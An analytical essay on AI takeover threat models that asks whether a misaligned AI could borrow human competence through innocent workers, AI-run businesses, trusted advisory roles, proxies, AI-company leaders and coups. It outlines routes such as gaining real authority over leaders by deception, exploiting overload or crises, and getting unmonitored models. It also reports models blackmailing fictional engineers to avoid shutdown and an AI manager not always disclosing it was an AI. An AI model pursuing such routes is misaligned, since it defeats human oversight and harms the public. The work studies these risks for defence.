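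For most AI systems, the simplest way to get a name for a payment account is probably through one cooperative user. An AI that persuades that person to open an account and add a card could then pay many others without persuading them of anything. If it needed twenty people, it would have to persuade only one, as long as that person's money lasted and they didn't check the statements closely.

### When the worker does not know the purpose

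Criminal law has an old rule, the innocent agent principle, for people who unknowingly carry out someone else's crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* illustrates it with an English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She gave part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, because she knew nothing about the poison.

The same rule would protect a worker who delivers a package without knowing that it is for a crime. But someone who suspects the truth and decides not to ask may count as wilfully ignorant, and a court could hold them responsible.

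When an innocent worker carries out a crime, the law normally holds whoever planned it responsible, but an AI has no legal personality and no criminal intent that a court would recognize. If a user asked for the crime, the user is guilty. If the user asked for something lawful and the agent chose a criminal method, the user didn't intend the crime and the developer may not have foreseen it. In that case, it could be that nobody is criminally liable, which legal scholars call a responsibility gap.

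*The AI Criminal Mastermind* tries to show how wide the liability gap is by considering four parties (user, AI, developer and worker) in five scenarios. Of the 20 combinations, the party is clearly liable in only one, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and the party escapes liability in nine. This count overstates the gap because five of those nine are the AI itself, which a court couldn't convict under any facts. The real gap is mostly in cases where the agent strays from lawful instructions or nobody can identify the user.

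When the user is unknown, the worker may be the only person the police can find. According to the article, this is likely to create pressure to hold workers responsible. The article proposes making both users and workers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. Workers would then have reason to ask more questions, which would make it harder to hire people who don't know what they are helping with. But the rule could also punish workers whom an AI had fooled, and someone doing a $10 errand has little ability to investigate the customer.

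Using workers who don't know what a job is for also has a drawback for the AI. Unlike an accomplice, an innocent worker who becomes suspicious has no fear of prison to keep them from going to the police, and has probably kept the messages.

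## Instructing, checking and managing human helpers

An odd job ends once the customer approves the photo, but a hidden computer has to keep running for months. The people who look after it will fall ill, misread instructions and turn up late, and somebody has to notice and deal with these problems. Some direct evidence of how well AI does this comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that gives AI agents real businesses and records what goes wrong. In 2026 it put two agents in charge of staff.

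Both experiments leave out the hardest parts of managing people for a hostile purpose, because the staff had a legal employer and nothing to hide from the police. An AI that struggled under these conditions would presumably struggle more with a secret project, but doing well would not show that it could run one.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist, and then ran the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's voice, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human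 input, and turning to its human "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.

Luna found workers without much trouble. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reports two full-time hires. By the summer Luna had hired three people, including a part-time employee who spoke to Pirate Wires (2026).

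Luna disclosed that it was an AI "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it", according to Andon Labs, as quoted by Good Morning America. Luna said the news would confuse candidates and put good ones off. It may have been wrong about this. Andon Labs' other AI manager, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm, and the first line of its job advertisement said that an AI was hiring. About 30 people applied, some with doctorates, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Both businesses had novelty value, so people elsewhere might be warier. Still, an AI can apparently recruit staff for lawful work without passing for human.

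Getting the staff to the shop on the right day was harder. SFist (2026) reported that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. The Next Web reported that the lapse came a day later, when Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. In both accounts, the shop lacked staff because Luna hadn't organized people who were willing to work.

Something similar happened in June, when John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy something while Luna was offline. An employee was in the shop and could have handled the sale, but needed a manager's permission in advance to take cash or cards, and nobody had given it. Torous and Noorily then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, and their mugs arrived broken.

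### The worker who came late

Shortly before hiring its staff, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). One worker then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna didn't apply the rule because the handbook was no longer in its memory.

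TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing an article from The Decoder, adds that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. One day, when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. The employee had also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

Accounts differ on whether Luna did anything about the worker's lateness. The Next Web describes months of escalating warnings and extra training. TechFeed cites an earlier Andon Labs report in which Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests and gave no warning for any of 27 unexcused late arrivals. The accounts may cover different periods. In either case, Luna did not dismiss the worker before people at Andon Labs stepped in.

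The researchers told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna found the rule but proposed only a verbal warning. The researchers pointed out that it had already held several formal conversations with the worker, including a written warning. Luna then went through the whole record and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had thought a person should hold the dismissal conversation, and Andon Labs was the legal employer in any case.

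As far as Andon Labs knows, this was the first time an AI boss fired a person. Luna supplied the rule and, when prompted, summarized the evidence, but people noticed the problem and rejected the first, weak proposal. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human manager would have acted much earlier.

Recording six of 17 lapses is a rate of about 35%. If a checker caught failures at that rate in the twenty-task plan discussed earlier and had each failed task they caught redone once, the plan's chance of success would rise from 1% to only about 4%, compared with 32% if the checker caught 90%. Lateness in a gift shop is a poor proxy for faulty wiring, and an AI might watch a vital task more closely. However, lateness is also among the easiest failures to detect, since it takes only a clock and a schedule.

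Staff reactions were mixed. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called it the easiest job he had ever had and his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that workers described having an algorithm for a boss as "nauseating" and "disgusting". An undemanding boss may be good at keeping people, which would matter to an AI whose helpers could report it, but people can stay in a job for years without doing much work.

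### Choosing a replacement

Luna had to hire again after the dismissal, which gives some evidence about whether an AI could pick a competent organizer. One applicant's record raised several concerns, including frequent job changes, which Luna took as a sign of broad experience. Andon Labs replayed the decision three times with each of seven AI models. According to TechFeed, the models recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 runs.

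Andon Labs then reminded the models what had gone wrong with the previous employee. In 18 of the 21 runs, the models proposed checking references first. Luna couldn't reach any of the applicant's references, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring, as the models did in 17 of the replays. Luna turned the applicant down only when Andon Labs required at least one successful reference check.

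This is a single applicant, who might have turned out to be excellent. The procedure is more worrying than the verdict, because in most runs the models recommended hiring without the references they had called for. The earlier guess that a language model could screen out a fake electrician assumed that knowing what to ask would be enough. An AI in hiding would have nobody to stop it from hiring someone before it got an answer.

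### A café whose staff correct its manager

Mona did better at the start. According to *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026), after some basic instructions it set up contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers. Much of this would be useful to somebody who wanted an AI to equip a rented office. Mona also hired sensibly, choosing Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years, over the applicants with doctorates.

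Ordering supplies went badly. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches because fresh ones spoiled too quickly. The baristas eventually displayed its stranger purchases to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

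Some errors came from limited memory. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that Mona loses access to old orders once they fall outside the limited amount of text the model can process at once. On some days it bought far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Limited memory doesn't explain why Mona ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It had never seen the kitchen and hadn't asked about it.

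The staff could make up for this because they knew what a café is for, and anyone who has worked in one can tell that 120 eggs are a mistake. A helper who doesn't know the AI's real purpose can't check its instructions this way. Someone who believes they are equipping an accountant's office will install the wrong computer without noticing, and can't tell whether an odd instruction is an error or serves the hidden purpose. So an AI that hides its aims from its helpers also loses much of their ability to correct it.

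Mona's mistakes also took up outsiders' time. It applied for the outdoor seating permit with its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. When it got an order wrong, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison objects that these people never agreed to take part in an experiment. An AI with something to hide would also have a selfish reason to avoid bothering the police.

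Andon Labs first ran Mona on Google's Gemini and later switched to OpenAI's GPT 5.5. Grzelczak found the first version flexible and not pushy, whereas the new one asks how much of everything is left, down to the box, and why a table didn't order cinnamon buns. On the day Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited, there were no cinnamon buns because Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable.

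Replacing the model therefore seems to have changed how closely Mona supervised people more than how well it did its own work, though the evidence is only one barista's impression and one bad day. The same article mentions a booking for 150 people that Mona forgot to tell the staff about, and a delivery at five on a Sunday morning when the driver had no key, but either model could have been responsible. The café is also easy to manage because it has few customers. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and neither of Andon Labs' businesses was making money.

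### Two gatherings in San Francisco

In the AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, AI agents work together on long projects while people watch and sometimes help. The agents have organized two events for people, a year apart, which allows a rough comparison.

In 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes weeks of confusion. OpenAI's o3, which was in charge of finding a venue, invented a budget. Over 26 days the agents sent eight emails to venues, and one negotiation ended when they learned the price was $7,500. AI Digest eventually told them to give up on a venue and pick a park. o3 then referred to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people, and all four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people kept telling them it wasn't real.

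Twenty-three people came to the event on June 18. One of the agents, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had tweeted a request for someone to run the evening, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. This supports the substitution objection a little, since agents that couldn't book a room did recruit a person who could run an event. The agents also got help they hadn't asked for, including from a member of the public who discovered that a library could be booked online.

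The second event took place on June 13, 2026, with newer models. This time AI Digest assigned Schiavo, an experienced organizer, to help from the first day. She offered two venues, signed the rental agreement for the one the agents chose, did the shopping and printing, and tested the equipment in the room.

| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Several weeks | Five days |
| Agents on the night | Included o3 and Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 |
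| Organizer | A volunteer, found late | Assigned at the start |
| Venue | A public park | A rented room |
| Number hoped for | A goal of 100 | Over 70 sign-ups |
| Number who came | 23 | 15 |

The figures for 2026 come from AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. It contains some minor errors, including treating a guestbook entry from the night of the event as the first by a person, although an anonymous visitor had apparently signed two days earlier. The attendance figure looks more reliable. It appears more than once and matches the title of a web page that an agent made that evening, and the sign-ups rise plausibly from 37 to over 50 to over 70. But all of this evidence comes from inside the project, so the figure depends on the accuracy of the project's records.

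Turnout is weak evidence about management here, because people often sign up for free events and stay home, and the second group had only five days. The preparation is better evidence, and it had improved a lot. Claude Opus 4.8 caught a wrong street address before it reached the flyers. Another model, Claude Fable 5, reviewed the materials from the viewpoint of a shy guest and found out-of-date times on a sign and a station where visitors would get stuck. Nothing like the imaginary mailing list appears in the summary.

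The agents did worse once people were in the room. Claude Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its opening cue because it was reorganizing its memory. Kimi K2.6 missed its turn twice, and Schiavo told the others to improvise. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents confidently gave three wrong answers. Schiavo kept the evening going with her own judgment, much as a recruited organizer would. It is hard to say how much of the improvement over 2025 came from better models and how much from her.

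### What instructions leave out

The difficulty of seeing the room is part of a wider problem with directing people from a distance. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is the part of a skill that people have trouble putting into words. A barista judges steamed milk by its sound and the heat of the jug, but would struggle to write down exactly what to listen for.

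In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None managed it from written sources alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and even those people didn't always know which details mattered.

An AI trained mostly on text might be missing the same details, and a novice who follows it can't supply them. Several trials have tested this, though mostly with models that are now old. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the most relevant, a randomized trial in which 153 people with little experience attempted unfamiliar laboratory work. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use AI models. Four of those 77 completed the whole core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without AI.

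The people with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. So the trial is compatible with either a useful benefit or a small harm. It is much stronger evidence that AI guidance didn't turn beginners into reliable technicians. When only about one person in 17 can finish a sequence, an AI that needs it done must find more capable people or try many times.

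A smaller experiment was more encouraging for AI guidance. For *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly divided eight employees with little robotics experience into two teams and asked them to operate a robot dog. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, compared with six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks that both finished. But much of the work was programming, which models do well, and the participants were technically skilled people at an AI company.

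Some of an AI's knowledge is lost in conversation with people. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and what to do. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, which was no better than a control group. They left out important information and didn't always take up the model's correct suggestions. The same could happen when a helper describes a fault over the phone, though the study didn't test hands-on work.

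An AI that can watch helpers work may be able to make up for much of their inexperience. Narang and colleagues (2021) tested software that guided nurses through heart ultrasound scans, telling them how to move the probe as the image changed. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and nearly 99% of the scans were good enough to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. The study didn't randomly assign any nurses to work without the software, which was built for this one job. Still, the software's continuous corrections let the nurses get these results without years of practice.

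This suggests that tacit knowledge is more of a barrier when a mistake only shows up weeks later than when an AI gets fast, clear feedback. A phone camera could help with connecting a computer, but would help less with judging whether a landlord has become suspicious.

### Money, devotion and scientists

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed more than a dozen people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had much of what an AI might try to gain by influencing people. It was rich, its inner circle was willing to kill, and it had recruited young scientists who believed in its leader. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) drew on interviews with former senior members to find out why the cult's weapons programs still performed so poorly.

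The cult's organization partly explains why money and devotion didn't produce reliable work, even with trained people doing it. Its strict hierarchy made projects easy to start and fund, because nobody had to convince anyone below the leader. But Danzig and colleagues found that the same hierarchy distorted how the cult developed and assessed them. Failures and accidents recurred for years.

An AI with devoted followers could have the same problem. A follower who thinks the leader can't be wrong is unlikely to report that the leader's plan isn't working, and an AI that relies on its followers' reports has few other ways to find out. The baristas in Stockholm didn't revere Mona, and they told it about the eggs within the week.

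Aum is an imperfect comparison, because an AI might know more science than the cult's leaders did and care less about flattery. Aum also did terrible harm in Tokyo despite being unreliable. Its failures are therefore stronger evidence that recruits aren't enough for a controlled takeover, which requires many things to go right, than that they aren't enough for an atrocity.

### Whether better models will close the gap

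Most of this evidence may soon be out of date, since many of the failures involve losing track of something and developers are working hard on memory. After an earlier experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices, the company saw "clear paths to improvement" for most of Claude's failures. A second phase with a newer model and better record-keeping largely eliminated loss-making weeks, according to The Next Web, though Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and impostors.

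Forgetting may also be easy to fix. A simple program could prompt an AI manager to reread its handbook every Monday. Small gains in reliability also add up over a long project. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI has a 5% chance each week of losing track of any given commitment. After six months, it would remember only about a quarter of them. If the weekly chance fell to 1%, it would remember more than three-quarters. In this way, an AI could go from a hopeless manager to a fairly dependable one without any dramatic advance.

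Luna's history is less encouraging. SFist reported that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened. By August, The Star and TechFeed both named the newer Claude Opus 4.8, although The Next Web still gave the older model. If Andon Labs did upgrade Luna, the better model didn't go back to the handbook until somebody told it to.

The replays suggest that capability helps with some decisions more than others. When Andon Labs gave seven models the case of the late worker, four recommended dismissal all three times, and the more capable models tended to be more consistent. In a separate test, the much older GPT-4o recommended dismissal in only 20% of runs. One newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, never recommended it. But every model wanted to hire the doubtful applicant, so the more capable models were no more careful about hiring a stranger, even though they tended to be firmer about an employee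 with a bad record.

Leniency might be a result of training rather than a limit on ability. Developers want assistants to be patient and agreeable, which makes it harder for them to discipline staff. Petersson told reporters that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", and he expects AI to run whole companies eventually. A misaligned system pursuing its own project might already check references more carefully than Luna did for a gift shop. All these tests predate the strongest models now available, so they are weak evidence about what an AI manager could do next year.

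If the optimists about AI managers are right, the period of visible failure could be short because AI would have learned to organize people, which is part of takeover competence. The substitution objection would then be right about the timing but wrong that willing people make that competence unnecessary. In that case, tests of AI managers would be a better guide to how much time is left than tests of persuasion.

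## Gaining an institution's authority through the people who hold it

An AI manager that forgets to staff its own shop would be better off with an organization that already has staff. If it won over a minister, a general or a chief executive, it would get payrolls, suppliers, middle managers and a workforce used to following that person's orders. This is the strongest form of the substitution objection. If the AI instead recruited an organizer, that person would have to build an organization from nothing, and the AI would have to guess whether they were any good. A ministry already works, and it is easy to find out who runs it.

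The AI still has to gain control over what the leader decides, and the organization has to carry those decisions out.

### Formal and real authority

An AI can gain control of an institution even if its leader stays in office and never knowingly takes orders from the AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how someone can keep formal authority, the right to decide, but lose real authority over the decisions. For example, shareholders have limited control over a company's board, and the top executives may dominate the board.

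In the model, a superior hires a subordinate to look for projects. The subordinate finds out what each project would bring with probability e, and the superior finds out independently with probability E. A superior who knows the answer picks the best project. If only the subordinate knows, the superior approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because choosing blindly would be worse. So the subordinate's choice prevails with probability

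(1 − E)e

The superior decides how hard to look by weighing the benefit of checking against its cost:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

B is the value of the superior's favorite project, and g′(E) is the cost of checking slightly more. In the simplest version, α is the chance that the superior and the subordinate favor the same project. The left side shrinks as e and α rise, so a superior checks less when the subordinate usually knows the answer and usually wants the same thing.

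The table applies this to a leader with an AI adviser. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the burden of checking rises linearly (E = 1 − αe).

| Adviser | Knows the answer (e) | Shares the leader's preference (α) | Leader finds out independently (E) | Adviser's choice prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50% | 50% | 75% | 13% |
| Trusted | 80% | 80% | 36% | 51% |
| Relied on | 95% | 95% | 10% | 86% |

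The leader's formal authority is the same in every row. What changes is how often the leader has any basis for using it.

In the model, both sides know how well their interests match. With a misaligned AI, the leader could only estimate α, and the AI could use deception to make that estimate far too high. If the leader in the bottom row thinks α is 95% when it is 50%, about 43% of all decisions will go against what the leader would have chosen with full information.

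Deception helps much less with e, because even an AI that successfully pretends to share a minister's aims can't pretend for long to know which supplier will deliver. This route therefore requires competence at analysis and advice, though not at running things. Developers are already trying to build that competence because customers want to buy it, so an AI might well have it before it could manage a warehouse.

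### From adviser to decision-maker

At first, a leader might ask the AI for drafts and have the staff check them. After a year of good drafts, the staff check only the important ones. People lower down then start showing their proposals to the AI before they show them to the leader, because proposals it criticizes tend to fail. The leader may then rarely see an option the AI would criticize. Sotala's imagined corporation, where nobody dares go against the AI's advice, is the end of this process.

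Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that speed up a superior's loss of control to subordinates. One is overload, because a superior responsible for too many activities has little time to learn about any of them. An AI can worsen the overload by producing proposals faster than anyone can read them. Another is urgency. In a version of the model where the superior can delay a project to investigate it, a short enough deadline leads to a cursory check or none. An AI could therefore gain control over a government faster during a crisis.

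They also suggest ways to measure real authority, which could help anyone worried about an AI adviser. One is to count how often the superior overrules the subordinate, although this misses proposals the subordinate never made because they would have failed. Another is to look at whose favor people in the organization seek. If department heads spend their time trying to please the AI, it probably has more authority than the organization chart shows.

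The model also explains why this process might stall before a hostile AI gains control of the decisions it cares about most. Approving a recommendation blindly makes sense only if the worst likely outcome is mediocre. A superior who thinks some of the options would be disastrous will want evidence that the AI isn't proposing one of them. Superiors also have reason to leave small matters alone and step in on large ones, so an AI with real authority over routine purchases wouldn't automatically gain it over an army.

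A leader can also check an AI's advice more easily by asking a second AI. This should help if the second system has different aims and the first can't influence it. Two copies of the same model, or two models with the same flaw in their training, might agree on bad advice.

### Leaders as proxies

*Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI could go further and take over a country through people like these. The post grew out of a debate with a friend who thought that power has something like an efficient market. The friend believed that people notice strange events and push back, whereas a computer system can be hacked suddenly.

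In reply, the post cites Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte as people who took over states, and argues that a superintelligent AI could do the same by helping a human proxy. Against the objection that such leaders never had total control, it argues that they had enough. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, and Stalin got the atomic bomb. Modern surveillance would also make it easier for a future dictator to check that people were obeying.

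Ord used similar examples to show that power doesn't require physical strength. The post adds that an AI could back many ambitious people at once as its proxies, then concentrate on those who make progress, so it wouldn't have to know in advance who would succeed.

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes a "coach", a program that reads the conversation so far and tells a human user what to say next, but never talks to the target itself. An AI could coach a politician through a negotiation in the same way, and the other negotiators would see only a politician who had become unusually good at negotiating.

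In a comment on the post, Kokotajlo also imagines a takeover in which people do everything, including the fighting, research and financial management. It would look like one group of people conquering the rest, although an AI would ultimately be directing them. In a second scenario, people use persuasion software on themselves to strengthen their belief in some cause, and the believers, not the AI, work out how to win.

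In that second scenario, people substitute most fully for the AI's own competence, since they supply the strategy as well as the labor. But it works best for ideologies that people already hold. Kokotajlo thinks it very unrealistic that people would use such software to give themselves a goal as alien as making paperclips. So it could produce a dangerous movement without giving a misaligned AI a way to pursue its own aims.

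### How much the historical examples prove

The examples are a selected sample, because most people with Lenin's ambitions fail and historians write fewer books about them. The post acknowledges this but argues that conscious, large-scale scheming for power is rare in the general population and much more common among dictators, which suggests that it works.

That seems right, but a trait can matter a great deal without making success likely. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has the trait, that half of all dictators have it, and that one person in 100 million becomes a dictator. Someone with the trait is then 500 times as likely as the average person to become a dictator, but their chance is still only one in 200,000. If an AI backed 100 such people and made each of them 100 times as likely to succeed, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one of them would take power. These figures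 are invented, but they show why backing many unknown schemers isn't enough. The AI would do much better to back people who are already close to power.

Luck also mattered. The post points out that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening, and argues that an AI could also fail for years and wait. It adds that AI may itself cause crises, for example through mass unemployment. But an AI model, unlike Lenin, may be replaced by a newer version within a year. If it has to wait a decade for its chance, it must survive many product cycles, or at least be confident that its successors will share its aims.

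The friend's point about adaptation is strongest against methods that an AI uses repeatedly and in public. Voters can learn to distrust a style of message, and rival politicians can get coaches too. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* thinks that if everyone had the same persuasive tools, more people would compete for power and it would be spread more evenly. Kokotajlo also expects persuasion tools to improve gradually while defenses against them improve too. None of this offers much protection to a leader talking privately with a trusted adviser, because rivals can't adapt to a conversation they don't see.

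Historical leaders also had bodies, a nationality, a reputation and years of personal contacts. A human proxy supplies all of these, so an AI's lack of them is a weak objection to the argument. The leaders' skill at organizing is a harder problem. An AI without that skill can't give it to a proxy, so it has to choose someone who already has it. But people capable of taking over a state tend to have plans of their own, and they are unlikely to remain anybody's proxy once they have an army. The conservatives who helped make Hitler chancellor in 1933, for example, expected to control him but failed.

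An AI could avoid much of this by skipping the rise to office and approaching whoever already holds it. If an assistant is popular enough, several candidates for the same job may be using it, and it will then have a relationship with whichever of them wins. It then needs only the slow growth of real authority described above, not a revolution or a talent for predicting who will win.

### The heads of AI companies

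According to *Slightly super persuasion will do*, the first and most obvious targets would be the people who run AI companies. They have tended to expect AI to turn out well, and like everyone else they think highly of what they helped make, so the AI would mainly have to convince them that it was as good as they already hoped.

An AI would gain a lot by influencing an AI company. The post argues that the company could then spread spyware through its customers' software, because AI models write code that runs almost everywhere. It could also reach nearly a billion people through its chatbot, including the small share who become strongly attached to it.

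Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what the head of an AI company could do. Their report is about people who use AI to seize power, but most of the same powers would be useful to an AI that had the chief executive's trust. Executives can direct computing power to a favored project, or demand an unrestricted and unmonitored model by citing productivity. As AI takes over research, they can replace human researchers with AI systems that answer only to them. Davidson and colleagues expect that employees would find this hard to stop.

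All of these are ordinary management decisions. A chief executive who believed the company had solved alignment could relax its safeguards without breaking a law or betraying anyone. This makes an AI company a better target than a government, where the decisions that matter most for a takeover tend to be plainly illegal.

However, the post has little evidence that such people are easy to persuade and relies largely on impressions of their characters. Running an AI company might also make a person harder to fool. Aghion and Tirole predict that superiors will keep control of the activities they know best from experience, since they can judge those without help. AI executives may be biased in favor of their models, but they know more than most ministers about how models fail, and they employ people whose job is to look for deception.

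Threats are another way to influence people in charge. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown in Anthropic's 2025 simulations. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test. But in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in other high-stakes tests.

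### Whether the organization follows its leader

Suppose the AI does win over a general or a president. Research on coups gives some idea of whether everybody else would follow.

For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled data on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He found that a coup is more like a coordination game, in which people do best by making the same choice as everyone else, than like a battle or a vote among officers. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side, so they join whichever side they expect the others to join, even if they dislike it.

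Suppose an officer gains one point by joining a coup that succeeds and loses four by joining one that fails. An officer who stays loyal loses one point if the coup succeeds and nothing if it fails. Joining is then the better choice if the officer thinks the coup has more than a two-thirds chance of succeeding. An officer who puts the chance at 60% will stay loyal, but a radio broadcast that raises this estimate to 70% will change the officer's decision without changing their opinion of the plotters.

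This gives the substitution objection some support, because the key resource is a shared belief and AI is good at producing convincing messages. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson describes a common tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call a meeting of senior officers, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others are on board. A coup may need very few soldiers, and Davidson and colleagues mention that ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

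Singh found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, which he attributes to the generals' greater ability to make success look certain. An AI would therefore gain much more by influencing a general to send a message than by sending the same message itself.

But even unanimous support at the top may not be enough. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed although all the high-level officers supported it. Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) says that Boris Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey, and they cancelled the attack on parliament. Persuasion decided the outcome, but it worked against the army's formal commanders.

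Orbach also thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and plotters elsewhere faced beliefs that no announcement could change. German officers in July 1944 would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive. In Japan in 1936, a rebellion collapsed after the emperor ordered the army to suppress it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters occupied a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Unlike those plotters, an AI could flood every channel with messages at once, but an AI working for the other side could do the same.

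### Orders that people refused

The events in Seoul on December 3, 2024 are a more direct test of what a leader can get an institution to do. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 and sent troops to the National Assembly. He had formal authority over the troops, and his defense minister was helping him.

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes what happened further down the chain of command. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let special forces helicopters cross the airspace over Seoul, because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. This delayed them by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to remove lawmakers, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. The army's 1st Corps sent nobody after its legal director reported that the order was unlawful. At 01:02, enough lawmakers had reached the chamber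 to vote for an end to martial law.

Others obeyed in part. According to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024), the head of the special forces sent his troops to the Assembly but says he defied the order to drag lawmakers out. The national police chief also sent officers there but, in Won's account, did not cooperate with orders to arrest politicians. Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?* argues that the plan would probably have succeeded if field commanders had not refused orders, and that generals mostly tried to do what Yoon wanted.

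So an AI that had won over the president, the defense minister and most of the generals might still have failed because of a few colonels. They didn't need to know who was behind the plan to obstruct it. The colonel who controlled the airspace stopped the helicopters simply because he got no proper explanation.

One case can't show how often this happens, and this plan was poor. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that the trial court, which sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026, did not consider the plan highly sophisticated. Both sides appealed. An AI adviser might have prepared a believable reason for the flight, or noticed that the helicopters needed clearance. But an AI that could reliably plan in such detail would already have some takeover competence.

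South Korean soldiers also refused orders that were obviously extraordinary. Asia News Network's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* describes a later proposal to give them a legal basis for challenging orders whose legality is clearly doubtful. A rule like that wouldn't stop an order to buy computers or award a contract to a particular supplier, and people carry out hundreds of such instructions without asking what they are for.

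Winning over a leader therefore seems to get the organization's staff to cooperate with normal business, but much less reliably with anything they would recognize as a seizure of power. An AI could try to break its plan into steps that all look normal. That takes more skill when its goal is more unusual, and the leader who has to sign the orders may not be able to help.

Davidson and colleagues treat this need for cooperation as one of the main protections against coups, because even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. They worry most that advanced AI will remove this protection by replacing those people with machines loyal to one person. They mention "powerful super-persuasion" only in a footnote, as one of several paths they leave out without judging how plausible each is.

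An AI that relies on people faces the risk that they will refuse. It could avoid that risk by replacing soldiers and officials with machines, but it would then need the abilities that, according to the substitution objection, people make unnecessary. Davidson and colleagues say the risks they describe depend on AI far more capable than the systems that existed when they wrote in 2025.

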